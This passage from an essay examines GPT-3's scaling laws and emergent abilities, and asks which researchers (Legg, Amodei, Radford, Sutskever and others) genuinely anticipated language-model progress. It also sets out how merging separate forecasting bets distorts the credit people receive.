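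The formulas also implied that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about five times bigger and train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI followed this approach when it built GPT-3, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that it used too little data.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to end eventually. If the data grows that slowly, the formula for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows, so at least one of them must fail. They calculated that the two formulas would start to conflict at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in the compute. They speculated that by then the models might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, so by their estimate the curve might flatten quite soon after GPT-3, or possibly before.

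### GPT-3

OpenAI published its results for GPT-3 in May 2020. By then Nvidia had built a language model with 8 billion weights, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Training Google's model, T5, took 382 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a tenth of what GPT-3 needed. GPT-3 was a large step beyond these models, but other companies were also building larger language models.

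GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens each. They trained a program to recognise pages that resembled their best sources, and used it to reduce 45 terabytes of web text to 570 gigabytes. They also deliberately repeated the better material, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered web pages.

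| System | Training text | Weights | How it does a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron, 2017 | Amazon reviews | About 80 million | A simple classifier reads its summary |
| GPT-1, 2018 | Unpublished books | 117 million | Further training on labelled examples |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 1.5 billion | It continues a text that sets the task |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia | 175 billion | The same, often with 10 to 100 examples in the text |

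GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples without any change to its weights. In one test, researchers had it recover words with random punctuation between the letters, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8 percent right with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example, and 67 percent with 100 examples. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 had mostly lacked this kind of ability.

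It is unclear how much of this was learning. Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3 might learn a task from scratch or recognise one from its training, and that this probably varies by task. Repairing words full of stray punctuation looks like a new skill, because such puzzles are rare on the web. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, because a few example sentences aren't enough to learn French from.

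LAMBADA directly tested the claim that returns were shrinking. The previous best score was 68 percent. GPT-3 scored 76 percent with no examples and 86 percent with examples showing that the answer had to be a single word. Some of the test passages had leaked into its training data, but it did about as well on those that had not. Bisk and colleagues were wrong about this test, though their wider argument concerned grounding, which LAMBADA doesn't measure.

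GPT-3's failures also gave reason to doubt that text was sufficient. It couldn't spell words backwards, and it did barely better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Getting this wrong is very close to the mistake about ice cream that Branwen says a perfect predictor could not make.

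### What a forecast of the loss leaves open

GPT-3's loss was much easier to predict than its abilities. The curve that OpenAI fitted to its new models was

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

which is the curve that Branwen extrapolated. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, C^−0.048 is about 0.675, so the loss is about 1.73. Kaplan's formula from January gives 1.76 for the same compute, so OpenAI could have predicted the result to within a few percent before seeing it. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 10 percent, to 1.55.

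A loss of 1.73 nats means that GPT-3 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 18 percent. A loss of 1.55 corresponds to 21 percent. GPT-3's loss was only a quarter lower than GPT-2's, which was about 2.3 nats. Branwen writes that the loss halved, but his figure for GPT-2, about 3.3, is in bits. The smaller drop makes the difference between the two models' abilities even more striking.

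The loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one ability affects only a small part of it. Sums, for example, are so rare on the web that a model can learn to do them without visibly changing its loss. According to the formula, the loss fell by about 12 percent between the version with 13 billion weights and the full GPT-3, while accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from under 10 percent to 80 percent. Memorising the answers can't explain this, because the researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 sums in the test and found only 17.

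Part of the jump may come from the scoring, which counted only completely correct answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 45 percent of the time, it will get the whole answer right about 9 percent of the time. If it improves to 93 percent per digit, it will get about 80 percent of the answers right. The underlying skill may have grown more smoothly than the scores suggest, but either way, nobody could have inferred it from the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned about this in advance. They compared the loss to economic growth, which can be perfectly smooth without showing which technologies are behind it.

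The pretraining argument's comparison with people has the same problem. At Kaplan's figure for web text of about 4.3 characters per token, 1.73 nats per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character. That is at the low end of Shannon's range for people, and slightly better than the 0.7 that Branwen uses. The comparison is rough because the texts are different, and Branwen thought that even a much larger successor would fall short of people. But GPT-3 could plausibly match people on average and still get the cheese question wrong, because it is much better at recalling names, quotations and legal boilerplate. The argument requires a model that predicts as well as a person in *every* passage, and an average can't show whether a model does.

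Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits". They suggested teaching models what people want, training them further with reinforcement learning, and adding images to connect their words to things in the world. They also thought that useful assistants might be better understood as systems that pursue goals than as ones that make predictions.

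## Who anticipated progress in language models

Anticipating GPT-3 meant expecting, before May 2020, that large networks trained to predict text would pick up many abilities nobody had trained them for. Predicting that neural networks would succeed, or that AGI would arrive around 2025, was not enough, because either prediction could have come true through robots and game-playing agents while language models remained unimportant.

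Five tests help to separate anticipation from hindsight:

- The person left a dated record from the time.
- The claim was about language models, and not about AI or neural networks in general.
- The person said how confident they were. A researcher who names ten promising techniques will often have named the winner, but may have given it only a 10 percent chance.
- The reason was correct. Suppose somebody in 2010 forecast fluent chatbots by 2020 because linguists would by then have written down all the rules of grammar. That person would have been right by luck.
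- The person committed resources, such as money, compute or years of work.

A dated record of a prediction should count for more than the ability to train the model. Without a record there is hardly anything to judge, and a student with one graphics card could have foreseen GPT-3 without being able to train it.

### Radford, the Baidu researchers, Sutskever and Hassabis

Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's papers on the sentiment neuron, GPT-1 and GPT-2, has the best record on text. In April 2017 he and his co-authors proposed a larger model and a broader mix of text. They had good reason to, since their network had learned to recognise a reviewer's mood only because this helped it predict the next letter. But researchers often end papers by proposing something bigger, rarely with an estimate of how likely it is to work, and Radford and his co-authors gave no probability either.

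Amodei credits Radford with persuading him. He told Patel that he had already accepted something like the pretraining argument in the abstract, but GPT-1 convinced him because the same model could be adapted to many other tasks with a little further training. He called it "sort of halfway to everywhere". His account is good evidence of how a colleague reacted to Radford's results, but it doesn't show what Radford himself had expected.

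Joel Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu published their measurements in December 2017, with language modelling as one of their four areas. They were forecasting how fast errors would fall as the training data grew, which is very different from forecasting that a text predictor would learn to translate or do arithmetic. Baidu also didn't follow up with a giant language model of its own. Branwen checked in late October 2020 and found that only GPT-3 had surpassed the 17 billion weights of Microsoft's model.

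Sutskever made the boldest prediction about language. In July 2017 he told Musk to expect convincing chatbots within three years, and GPT-3 came out two months before that deadline. His three other forecasts with the same deadline failed, a poor record given how sure he sounded. He was right that researchers needed much more hardware, but wrong to expect the missing algorithm to come from self-play. That expectation is odd, because three months earlier he had co-written the paper on the sentiment neuron.

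Hassabis anticipated a good deal about learning agents, but before GPT-3 he doubted that a machine could learn much from text alone. He has since admitted that he was wrong.

### Legg's two explanations of his forecast

Legg is a harder case, because he has explained his forecast of AGI in two different ways. When Patel asked him in 2023 how he had arrived so early at a date that now looked reasonable, Legg said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more of both would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find them. Better algorithms would then make compute and data worth more, which would attract further investment. By the 2020s, it should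 be possible to train a model on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and this would start to unlock AGI.

That sounds a lot like the history of GPT-3. But in his 2009 post, he had said the main question was how to find the right algorithms, and looked to the brain for hints.

The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Growing compute and data explain *when* Legg expected AGI, and the brain explains *how* he expected researchers to build it. In both accounts, researchers still have to discover the algorithms. Legg's writing from the time also supports some of the 2023 account. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he discusses Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing power and mentions a paper in which graphics cards made training large deep belief networks about 100 times faster. So by 2009 he was already connecting cheap hardware with neural networks.

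Legg's forecast for AGI hardly changed between 2011 and 2023. In a 2011 post that Patel quoted, Legg left his earlier prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution, which is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mean was 2028 and its peak was 2025. If the curve starts in 2011, its halfway point is about 2027. In 2023 he gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, which is almost the same.

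Legg doesn't make the argument about data in the 2009 post, and the sentence from 2011 gives dates without reasons. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), described three ways in which people might build intelligent machines: a theoretical breakthrough, a simulation of the brain, and artificial evolution, in which a program breeds better and better agents. It discussed computing power at length, but didn't rest any of the three on growing quantities of training data. Legg reviewed his predictions every year, so he may have made the argument in another post. Unless somebody finds one, this part of his explanation is a later recollection. It is also the part that makes him seem to have anticipated language models.

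Legg more likely had in mind everything that a person sees, hears and does than words alone, so even a copy dated 2001 would not have been a forecast about text. A child who hears 6 million words a year would, at that rate, hear about 480 million in 80 years, and by 2016 Google's researchers had trained a model on 800 million words of news. If Legg's threshold had been about words, researchers would have crossed it well before the 2020s.

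Legg's statements about his confidence are also hard to reconcile. He remembers thinking it very likely that people would find scalable algorithms, but his thesis called true breakthroughs "rare and highly unpredictable" and said that little could be done to estimate their chances. Eighteen months later, he wrote on his blog that he was 90 percent sure AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The blog is probably closer to what he believed, since doctoral students have reason to be cautious, especially about a subject that Legg described as almost taboo among researchers.

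### Text compression in Legg's thesis

DeepMind's best claim to have anticipated language models comes from Shane Legg's thesis, written before the company was founded. One chapter surveys ways to measure machine intelligence, including the computer scientist Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, with a test of how well a machine compresses text.

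Compressing a text and predicting it are mathematically the same task. If a program gives the next letter a probability of 1/2, it can store that letter in one bit. A probability of 1/4 takes two bits and 1/1,024 takes ten, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Legg reported that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people needed about 1 because they can also draw on their knowledge of the world and follow the argument. At those rates, 100 megabytes of text would shrink to about 19 megabytes for the programs and 12.5 for people. Legg mentioned a prize, set up by his supervisor Marcus Hutter, for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. He added that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass a Turing test, since it could predict which replies a person was likely to give.

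In 2008, a future founder of DeepMind described what would become GPT-3's training goal and explained why a system that succeeded at it would be able to converse at a human level. Apart from Radford's papers, nothing the other researchers wrote before 2018 comes as close to anticipating progress in language models.

Prediction also came first in the theory that Legg was working on. Its starting point is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method for predicting any sequence. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and combines their predictions. For example, 1, 3, 5, 7 might continue with 9, because these are the odd numbers. It might also continue with 33, because the formula

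2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

produces the same first four numbers. The method favours 9, since the program for odd numbers is shorter. Hutter turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. Roughly, AIXI predicts what would follow from each course of action open to it and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, because it needs infinite computation.

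In 2023 Legg told Patel that the success of language models was "very aligned" with his thesis. He said that, given a fantastically good sequence predictor, a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step". The design of AIXI supports this, because AIXI is a predictor with search and rewards added. But in 2008 he put much more emphasis on what a predictor lacks. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His main criticism of another test, made up of puzzles such as continuing "a, d, g, j", was that a very good sequence predictor could score highly and still fail at problems that required interaction.

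DeepMind did not make text prediction its main programme largely because of that criticism, since someone who thinks intelligence is about achieving goals will want to build an agent. Legg also reported an objection to compression tests that resembles the argument for grounding, which is that a young child knows a great deal about how to get around in the world, but almost none of it would help to compress an encyclopedia. Hassabis held a similar view of language, so neither founder had much reason to push for text prediction.

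The theory also came without a practical method. Legg had shown in the thesis that no program can learn to predict every sequence a computer could generate, and that predicting even a moderately wide range of sequences is seriously difficult because the predictor itself has to be so complicated. A pretrained network with 175 billion weights is complicated, so the result doesn't rule out GPT-3, but few readers in 2008 would have concluded from it that they should build one. Legg thought progress would come if somebody discovered an elegant algorithm that could efficiently predict many kinds of sequence, and he had no idea when that would be. It would have been hard to found a company on this, whereas the brain offered a working example that thousands of people were studying.

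The thesis contains another idea that could have led towards GPT-3. Legg was impressed that the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles language, planning and vision, has nearly the same six layers throughout. When experimenters rewired newborn ferrets so that sights reached the hearing region and sounds reached the visual one, each region learned to process what it received. Legg thought this suggested that all regions might share a single learning mechanism and differ because of the information that passes through them. This is one of the best arguments from biology for the strong scaling hypothesis, and Branwen alludes to it when he defines that hypothesis. Hassabis and his co-authors later drew the opposite lesson from the brain.

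In 2008, Legg had arguments for both powerful sequence prediction and a single uniform learning system. Together they come close to an argument for training a large, plain network to predict text, but he discussed them as separate routes to machine intelligence, and there is no sign that he combined them. He still doesn't think scale alone will be enough. He told Patel that giving models a memory for particular events would probably take a new architecture, and that they would not be truly creative without search.

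### Amodei's dates

Amodei's idea is close to right, but its date is in doubt. In 2026 he told Patel that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, and that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, which would put the document in the summer of 2018. But he also remembers Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, as coming out a couple of years after his own document, and that fits 2017 much better.

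Amodei may have seen GPT-1 early, since he worked at OpenAI and says in the same interview that Radford worked on the model in 2017. But GPT-1 was a transformer, and Google's researchers only published that design in June 2017, so he is very unlikely to have written the document before the second half of that year. He may instead have written it in 2018 and misremembered it as earlier, which a dated copy would confirm or rule out.

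The date affects how much evidence he had. In 2017 there was little public sign that a single pretrained text model could be adapted to many tasks, but by July 2018 he could have read about both ULMFiT and GPT-1. Both dates are well before GPT-3, although the document was about scaling in general.

He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing". This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 statement that he had formed his view between 2014 and 2017. The two statements are compatible if he meant the scaling of *language models*, which OpenAI measured in detail for a study published in January 2020. It is also unclear what he thought had a 50 percent chance. He and Patel were discussing whether AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If he meant that something like this would eventually happen, the forecast can't be judged yet.

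His estimate of 50 percent was respectable. If his colleagues would have said 5 percent, he thought the idea ten times as likely as they did. But 50 percent is far from certainty, which his admirers tend to forget. Patel introduced him in 2023 as one of the very few people who had "seen scaling coming for years".

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei recalled thinking that GPT-3 had more or less grasped the essence of language. He expected larger models to keep improving, but wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might be a more efficient use of effort. He said he had not been prescient about this, and that there turned out to be much further to go. He also said that AI had looked far away to him until AlexNet in 2012, so Branwen is wrong to include him among the few people who, in 2010, would have predicted the coming decade of ever larger neural networks.

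The best record from the time of what Amodei expected is the January 2020 study of scaling laws, which lists him as last author and Radford among the others. It is dated and makes numerical predictions about language models. But it came out only four months before GPT-3, when OpenAI was presumably well into preparing to train the model.

The table applies the five tests to everyone, up to May 2020. "Missing" means the papers, posts, emails and interviews discussed so far don't settle the point, so it doesn't count against the person.

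| Person | Dated record | About language models | Confidence | Reason | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Thesis of 2008, post of 2009 | Text compression as a test, but no forecast | Given for AGI; missing for language | Growing compute is on record; growing data is missing | DeepMind, mostly for agents |
| Hassabis | Interview of 2010, business plan | Yes, but sceptical | Missing | Wrong about how much text can teach | DeepMind, mostly for agents |
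| Sutskever | Emails and a paper of 2017 | Convincing chatbots within three years | Sounded sure; probability missing | Right about hardware, but relied on self-play | OpenAI's compute, mostly for Dota until 2019 |
| Amodei | Paper of January 2020; dated copy of his earlier document missing | Paper yes, document no | 50 percent, from memory only | Largely right | Helped to lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
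| Radford | Papers of 2017 to 2019 | Yes | Missing | Largely right | Years of his own work, with little compute at first |
| Baidu researchers | Paper of December 2017 | One of four areas | Missing | Right about errors; no claim about new abilities | No model above 17 billion weights by October 2020 |

Nobody passes all five tests on documents alone. Radford comes closest, since the only thing the documents don't show is that he was confident. Amodei may well have understood the general principle earlier and more fully, but most of the evidence for this is his own memory.

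### Whether anyone predicted GPT-3's abilities

These are all forecasts of a general direction. Predicting what a model of a given size would be able to do is a much more demanding standard. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen asks whether anyone predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear, and answers "Not that I know of." In a December 2020 note, he adds that nobody is on record as successfully predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

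That he knows of no case is some evidence that there wasn't one, because he had been collecting results about scaling since at least 2019. But he doesn't describe a systematic search, and he couldn't have seen forecasts that a laboratory kept private.

OpenAI's scaling law is the most obvious of a few possible counterexamples to Branwen's claim about GPT-3's abilities. Branwen himself writes that the benefits of scale continued as OpenAI had forecast, but the law predicted GPT-3's loss, not its abilities.

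Branwen also cites another, older forecast of prediction error, extrapolated from recurrent networks, which put human-level text prediction "10 to 20 more years of research" away. The test used shuffled sentences from the news. GPT-2's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 43 equally likely words, while the estimate for people, itself a heavy extrapolation, was 12. OpenAI left this test out for GPT-3 because too much of it had leaked into the training data, so nobody can say whether GPT-3 was ahead of the forecast.

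Sutskever's promise of convincing chatbots concerned an ability and had a deadline. But he named no model size or score, and people can disagree about what counts as convincing. Branwen's statement has none of these three problems.

It is not surprising that nobody predicted when particular abilities would appear. Amodei, who worked on both GPT-2 and GPT-3, compared the problem to predicting the weather in his interview with Patel, because the averages are predictable, like the loss, but any particular day is not. He also described how an ability can grow unseen. The probability that a model gives to the correct answer to a sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets such sums right. On a test of 2,000 sums, that would raise the expected score only from practically zero to two. Someone who had tracked these probabilities in small models might have reasonably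 guessed when larger ones would learn to add.

In the same note from December 2020, Branwen writes that even after GPT-3, almost no researcher was willing to predict publicly what a model with a trillion weights would be able to do.

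## How treating the two bets as one distorts credit

Gwern Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that people usually called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in May 2020. Half a year later, once people had seen what the model could write, researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". He names nobody, so this is only his impression, but it is a good reason to check what each retrospective gives people credit for.

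### What the retrospectives credit

In an online discussion in 2023, Branwen wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. In his view, Legg based his forecast of human-level AI in the mid-2020s half on the growth of computing power and half on excitement about neuroscience, and researchers have since forgotten or abandoned most of DeepMind's neuroscience-based work. Branwen thought Moravec had done pretty well but had underrated training and expected robots too early. He considered Amodei a relative latecomer whose idea about compute had aged well, though his 2013 views on safety had not. Branwen said he had got the timing wrong himself.

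Branwen keeps the two bets separate by saying which part of each person's view held up. But a reader who remembers only the line about "everyone except Legg" will probably credit Legg with foreseeing the scaling of language models, though Branwen does not claim this. Branwen is also too harsh on Amodei. He writes that Amodei seemed to think in 2013 that neural networks would be easy to align and to confine to answering questions, but in MIRI's transcript, Amodei doubted one class of failures and readily accepted another.

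Yudkowsky gives credit even more narrowly, to one person for one prediction rather than to everyone who had liked neural networks. In late 2021 Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind, asked whether GPT-3 was evidence against Yudkowsky's views. In the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky answered that it was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. He did not think this showed that a GPT with 3 × 10^14 weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a human.

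Even so, some of the credit spread to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI. Yudkowsky called Amodei's viewpoint close to Christiano's, and Ngo recalled that Christiano had been optimistic about language in the summer of 2018. Ngo added that he didn't know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had got by then. It would have been much easier to be optimistic about language after seeing an early GPT-2.

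Other retrospectives credit whole groups. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), writes that "a small cadre of EAs figured out scaling laws early". EAs, or effective altruists, belong to a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. This is only partly praise, because he thinks the discovery made it safe to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training runs and so sped up the technology these people feared. He correctly ties the credit to scaling rather than to deep learning in general, but he doesn't mention that Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu had published similar curves for language and three other areas in 2017.

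Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits a broader group. As a journalist, he went to an effective altruism conference in 2015, found it full of talk about AI risk, and wrote an article for Vox worrying that the movement was wasting its time. He now says he was plainly wrong, and discloses that he works for a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He writes that the people he met shared an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important and would probably improve quickly. He concludes that he trusts the community that predicted transformative AI and its dangers "much, much more".

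Matthews is right about the community's openness to AI, and he concedes that his rule is blunt and that the community's members disagree a great deal. But that openness is different from either bet. A person could be open to AI in 2015 while thinking, as Yudkowsky did, that safe AI would need something more transparent than a neural network. When deep learning succeeded, the whole community's reputation rose, including that of members who had not expected it to succeed so soon.

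Ngo has made the related point that many of the few people who predicted fast progress in AI also predicted that it might threaten humanity's existence. This too merges the two bets, because "fast progress" covers both of them and several others, and it uses success in predicting progress to support a forecast about existential risk.

### Four ways to give the wrong credit

The simplest mistake is to credit someone for a claim they did not make. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) describes an example from outside both laboratories. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement building it with a few deep insights and little computing power. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating both compute and "content", which roughly means data. That sounds like an early argument for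 scaling, and Garfinkel thinks it fits the following decade better than Yudkowsky's picture does. But Hanson wasn't imagining deep learning. He praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer as logical rules, and Garfinkel calls Cyc a clear dead end. Hanson deserves credit for predicting that compute and data would matter, but not for predicting which method would make use of them.

The same mistake leads to crediting Legg with forecasting GPT-3. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes his prediction, from the end of 2011, of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. Language was one of four basic abilities in that prediction, alongside vision, sound and movement, and he did not describe a system that, like GPT-3, learned everything from text.

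People can also easily credit a whole laboratory with what a few of its members thought. Henryaj quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI decided to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that it would work, and some argued for growing the models more gradually. Amodei got his way because other leaders backed him. If Hao is right, many people at OpenAI still did not believe in scaling only months before GPT-3, and someone who hires or quotes a former OpenAI researcher for their foresight may have picked one of the doubters.

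By contrast, people blame all of DeepMind for missing language models, although some of its researchers were training them and others had seen abilities emerge that nobody had designed. The leaders decided for the laboratory, so it makes sense to say that DeepMind did not build GPT-3, but much less sense to attribute a single view to everyone who worked there.

A third error is to treat a plausible date as proof of the reasoning behind it. If 20 people with no insight picked dates for AGI at random between 2010 and 2050, and it arrived in 2030, about five of them would be within five years. Any reasons those five had published would then look prophetic. Legg's date of about 2025 to 2028 still looks reasonable, and the half of his argument about computing power deserves some of the credit. The success of language models gives very little support to the other half, because these models draw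 little on the discoveries about the brain that excited him in 2009.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the opposite mistake in *On being wrong about AI*, giving successful forecasters too little credit. He writes that the few people who predicted what happened, notably Kurzweil, made other predictions so absurdly precise (such as a Singularity around 2045) that they can't have been using a sound method. But a forecaster can use a good method for one question and a bad one for another. Kurzweil's claim that computing would keep getting cheaper was well supported, and Legg could build on it without accepting the 2045 prediction.

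The last error, which has the largest consequences, is to give people more credence on whether AI will kill us because they foresaw how capable it would become. The pattern Ngo describes seems to support doing this, but it would appear even if the people involved had no special insight into danger, because anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon must also expect it to become powerful soon. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people expect fast progress, and 6 of those 10 also expect a catastrophe. None of the other 90 do, because they don't think AI will be capable of causing one. If progress turns out to be fast, 60 percent of the people who predicted it will also be predicting disaster, even though those predictions of disaster have not yet been tested.

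The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* offers a rough check on whether accurate short-term forecasters are more or less worried about long-term risks. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute compared each person's accuracy on those with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, meaning that people who had forecast the previous three years well were not clearly more or less worried about the rest of the century.

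This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 38 questions included the price of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, so someone could score well without any insight into AI. The groups of participants also differed very little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The gap was wider on AI itself. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. So the experts had more foresight about AI, although they too thought the actual results unlikely. The tournament can't rule out that foresight about AI in particular goes with better judgment about its dangers, but it does show that nobody should assume so.

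Branwen's own record shows that someone can understand the models well and still misjudge the companies. In May 2022, with his view of scaling well confirmed, he predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. ChatGPT came out that November and set off a rush to provide such access. In a later note, Branwen calls the prediction his most important wrong one. The danger from AI depends on companies and governments as well as on models, so understanding the models isn't enough to predict it.

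### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how merging the bets distorts credit. Suppose you start at even odds that a forecaster has good judgment about AI, and that people with good judgment get a difficult call right 30 percent of the time, while people without it do so 10 percent of the time. People with good judgment are then three times as likely to get the call right, so a correct call multiplies the odds by 3. After one correct call the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent. After two they are 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

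If we treat the two bets as one, everyone who "was right about deep learning" gets credit both for backing neural networks before most researchers accepted them and for backing scaling before GPT-3.

| What the forecaster did | Difficult calls | Chance of good judgment | Chance under the merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backed neural networks in 2009, but never scaling | 1 | 75% | 90% |
| Adopted neural networks in 2014, backed scaling in 2018 | 1 | 75% | 90% |
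| Backed neural networks in 2009 and scaling in 2018 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Adopted neural networks in 2014 and scaling in 2021 | 0 | 50% | 90% |

If you think someone is 90 percent likely to have good judgment but the right figure is 75 percent, the chance that you are trusting someone with poor judgment is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 10. The person in the bottom row, who took up each idea once it was safe, benefits most from putting both bets under one label.

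The result also depends on your starting estimate. Even odds are generous for someone whose record on AI you don't know. If you start at 10 percent, one correct call brings you to 25 percent and two bring you to 50, so crediting someone with both calls when they got only one right doubles your estimate.

The top row includes no penalty for the missed call on scaling. If the forecaster had bet against scaling, her odds of having good judgment should fall slightly. People with good judgment miss such a call 70 percent of the time and people without it 90 percent, so a miss multiplies the odds by about 0.78. That lowers the probability that she has good judgment from 75 percent to 70. Failing to foresee GPT-3 is only weak evidence against the judgment of someone like Hassabis, because nearly everybody failed to.

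### Who might have earned both

Sutskever is the best candidate for credit on both bets, since he helped build AlexNet and was asking for far more hardware by 2017. But he wanted the hardware partly to find missing algorithms, so he was betting on scale but not yet on the strong scaling hypothesis. If we give the second bet a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, his odds are 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 percent.

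The others deserve credit for one of the two bets or part of one. Amodei and Radford took up deep learning after AlexNet had made it respectable, so their credit is for what they did later. Amodei's also depends on when he wrote his document about compute, which is uncertain. Legg took deep networks seriously early, but only as one technique among several, and he did not bet on scale alone.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen describes the hypothesis as an old idea held by a few neural network pioneers and some more recent researchers. If so, several people should have made both bets. But his list of believers includes Moravec, who never committed himself to neural networks, and Amodei, whom Branwen later called a latecomer. Some of the pioneers may well deserve credit for both bets, but we would need a dated statement from each of them to show it.

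### Three objections

One could argue that the early backers of deep learning still deserve nearly all the credit because theirs was much the harder bet. Branwen's recollections support the claim that it was harder. He says that in 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher who tirelessly promoted his laboratory's work, had little better to show than a win in a contest to read handwritten digits. By 2018 neural networks clearly worked, and the remaining question was how far they would go.

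But this argument supports giving the two bets different weights, which is impossible once they share a label. Suppose that backing neural networks in 2009 multiplies the odds by 5 and backing scaling in 2018 only by 2. The early backer of neural networks then gets 83 percent, the later backer of scaling 67, and someone who did both 91. Merging the bets now gives the later backer 24 percentage points too much credit, up from 15 before. Scaling also doesn't seem to have been an easy call, since many experts found GPT-3 disappointing even after reading the results.

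The two groups did share people and ideas, which is another objection to separating them. Vinyals worked on Google's large language models before he spoke for DeepMind. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, at OpenAI, published a paper with Legg and Jan Leike, at DeepMind, on training agents from people's choices between short video clips. That method later helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Henryaj credits the method to Christiano and Amodei, whom he calls early effective altruists, and leaves out the half of the team at DeepMind.

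The overlap is a good reason to look at what individuals believed rather than what "DeepMind" and "OpenAI" believed. The claims are still distinct, since two people can write a paper together and disagree about whether text is enough. The overlap also reduces the credit that some people deserve. Multiplying by 3 for every correct call assumes that each person worked it out alone. If one of five colleagues persuaded the other four to believe in scaling, those four have shown that they can recognise a good argument, which deserves some credit, but less than coming up with it.

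The most serious objection is that forecasters may deserve credit for sound reasoning even when it led them to a wrong forecast. Between about 2018 and 2021, some people started from OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. They concluded that the trend had to stop because nobody would pay that much, and that unless AGI arrived first, disappointment and a collapse in funding would follow. The argument was clear and used the best public data. It went wrong mainly because compute had been growing much more slowly than OpenAI thought, which left room for years of further growth.

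The people who predicted fast progress deserve credit for the better forecast, even if those who were wrong had clear reasons. But clear reasoning should still count when deciding whom to listen to next, because a clear argument can be repaired. Once better measurements had corrected the doubling time, anyone who had reasoned this way could see which premise had failed and redo the calculation, while someone who had simply felt sure that AI was coming had no calculation to correct.

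Hassabis's mistake about language was similar, because he had a definite reason for it and later said which belief had failed. He should get some credit for that, separate from any credit for the forecast. But people should get this kind of credit only for reasons they recorded before the outcome, because otherwise they will invent sound reasons afterwards as easily as they invent predictions. Aaronson says that even with hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. If he is right, some of the people who did predict it were lucky, and their reasons deserve less credit than their results suggest.

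### Whose judgment to trust now

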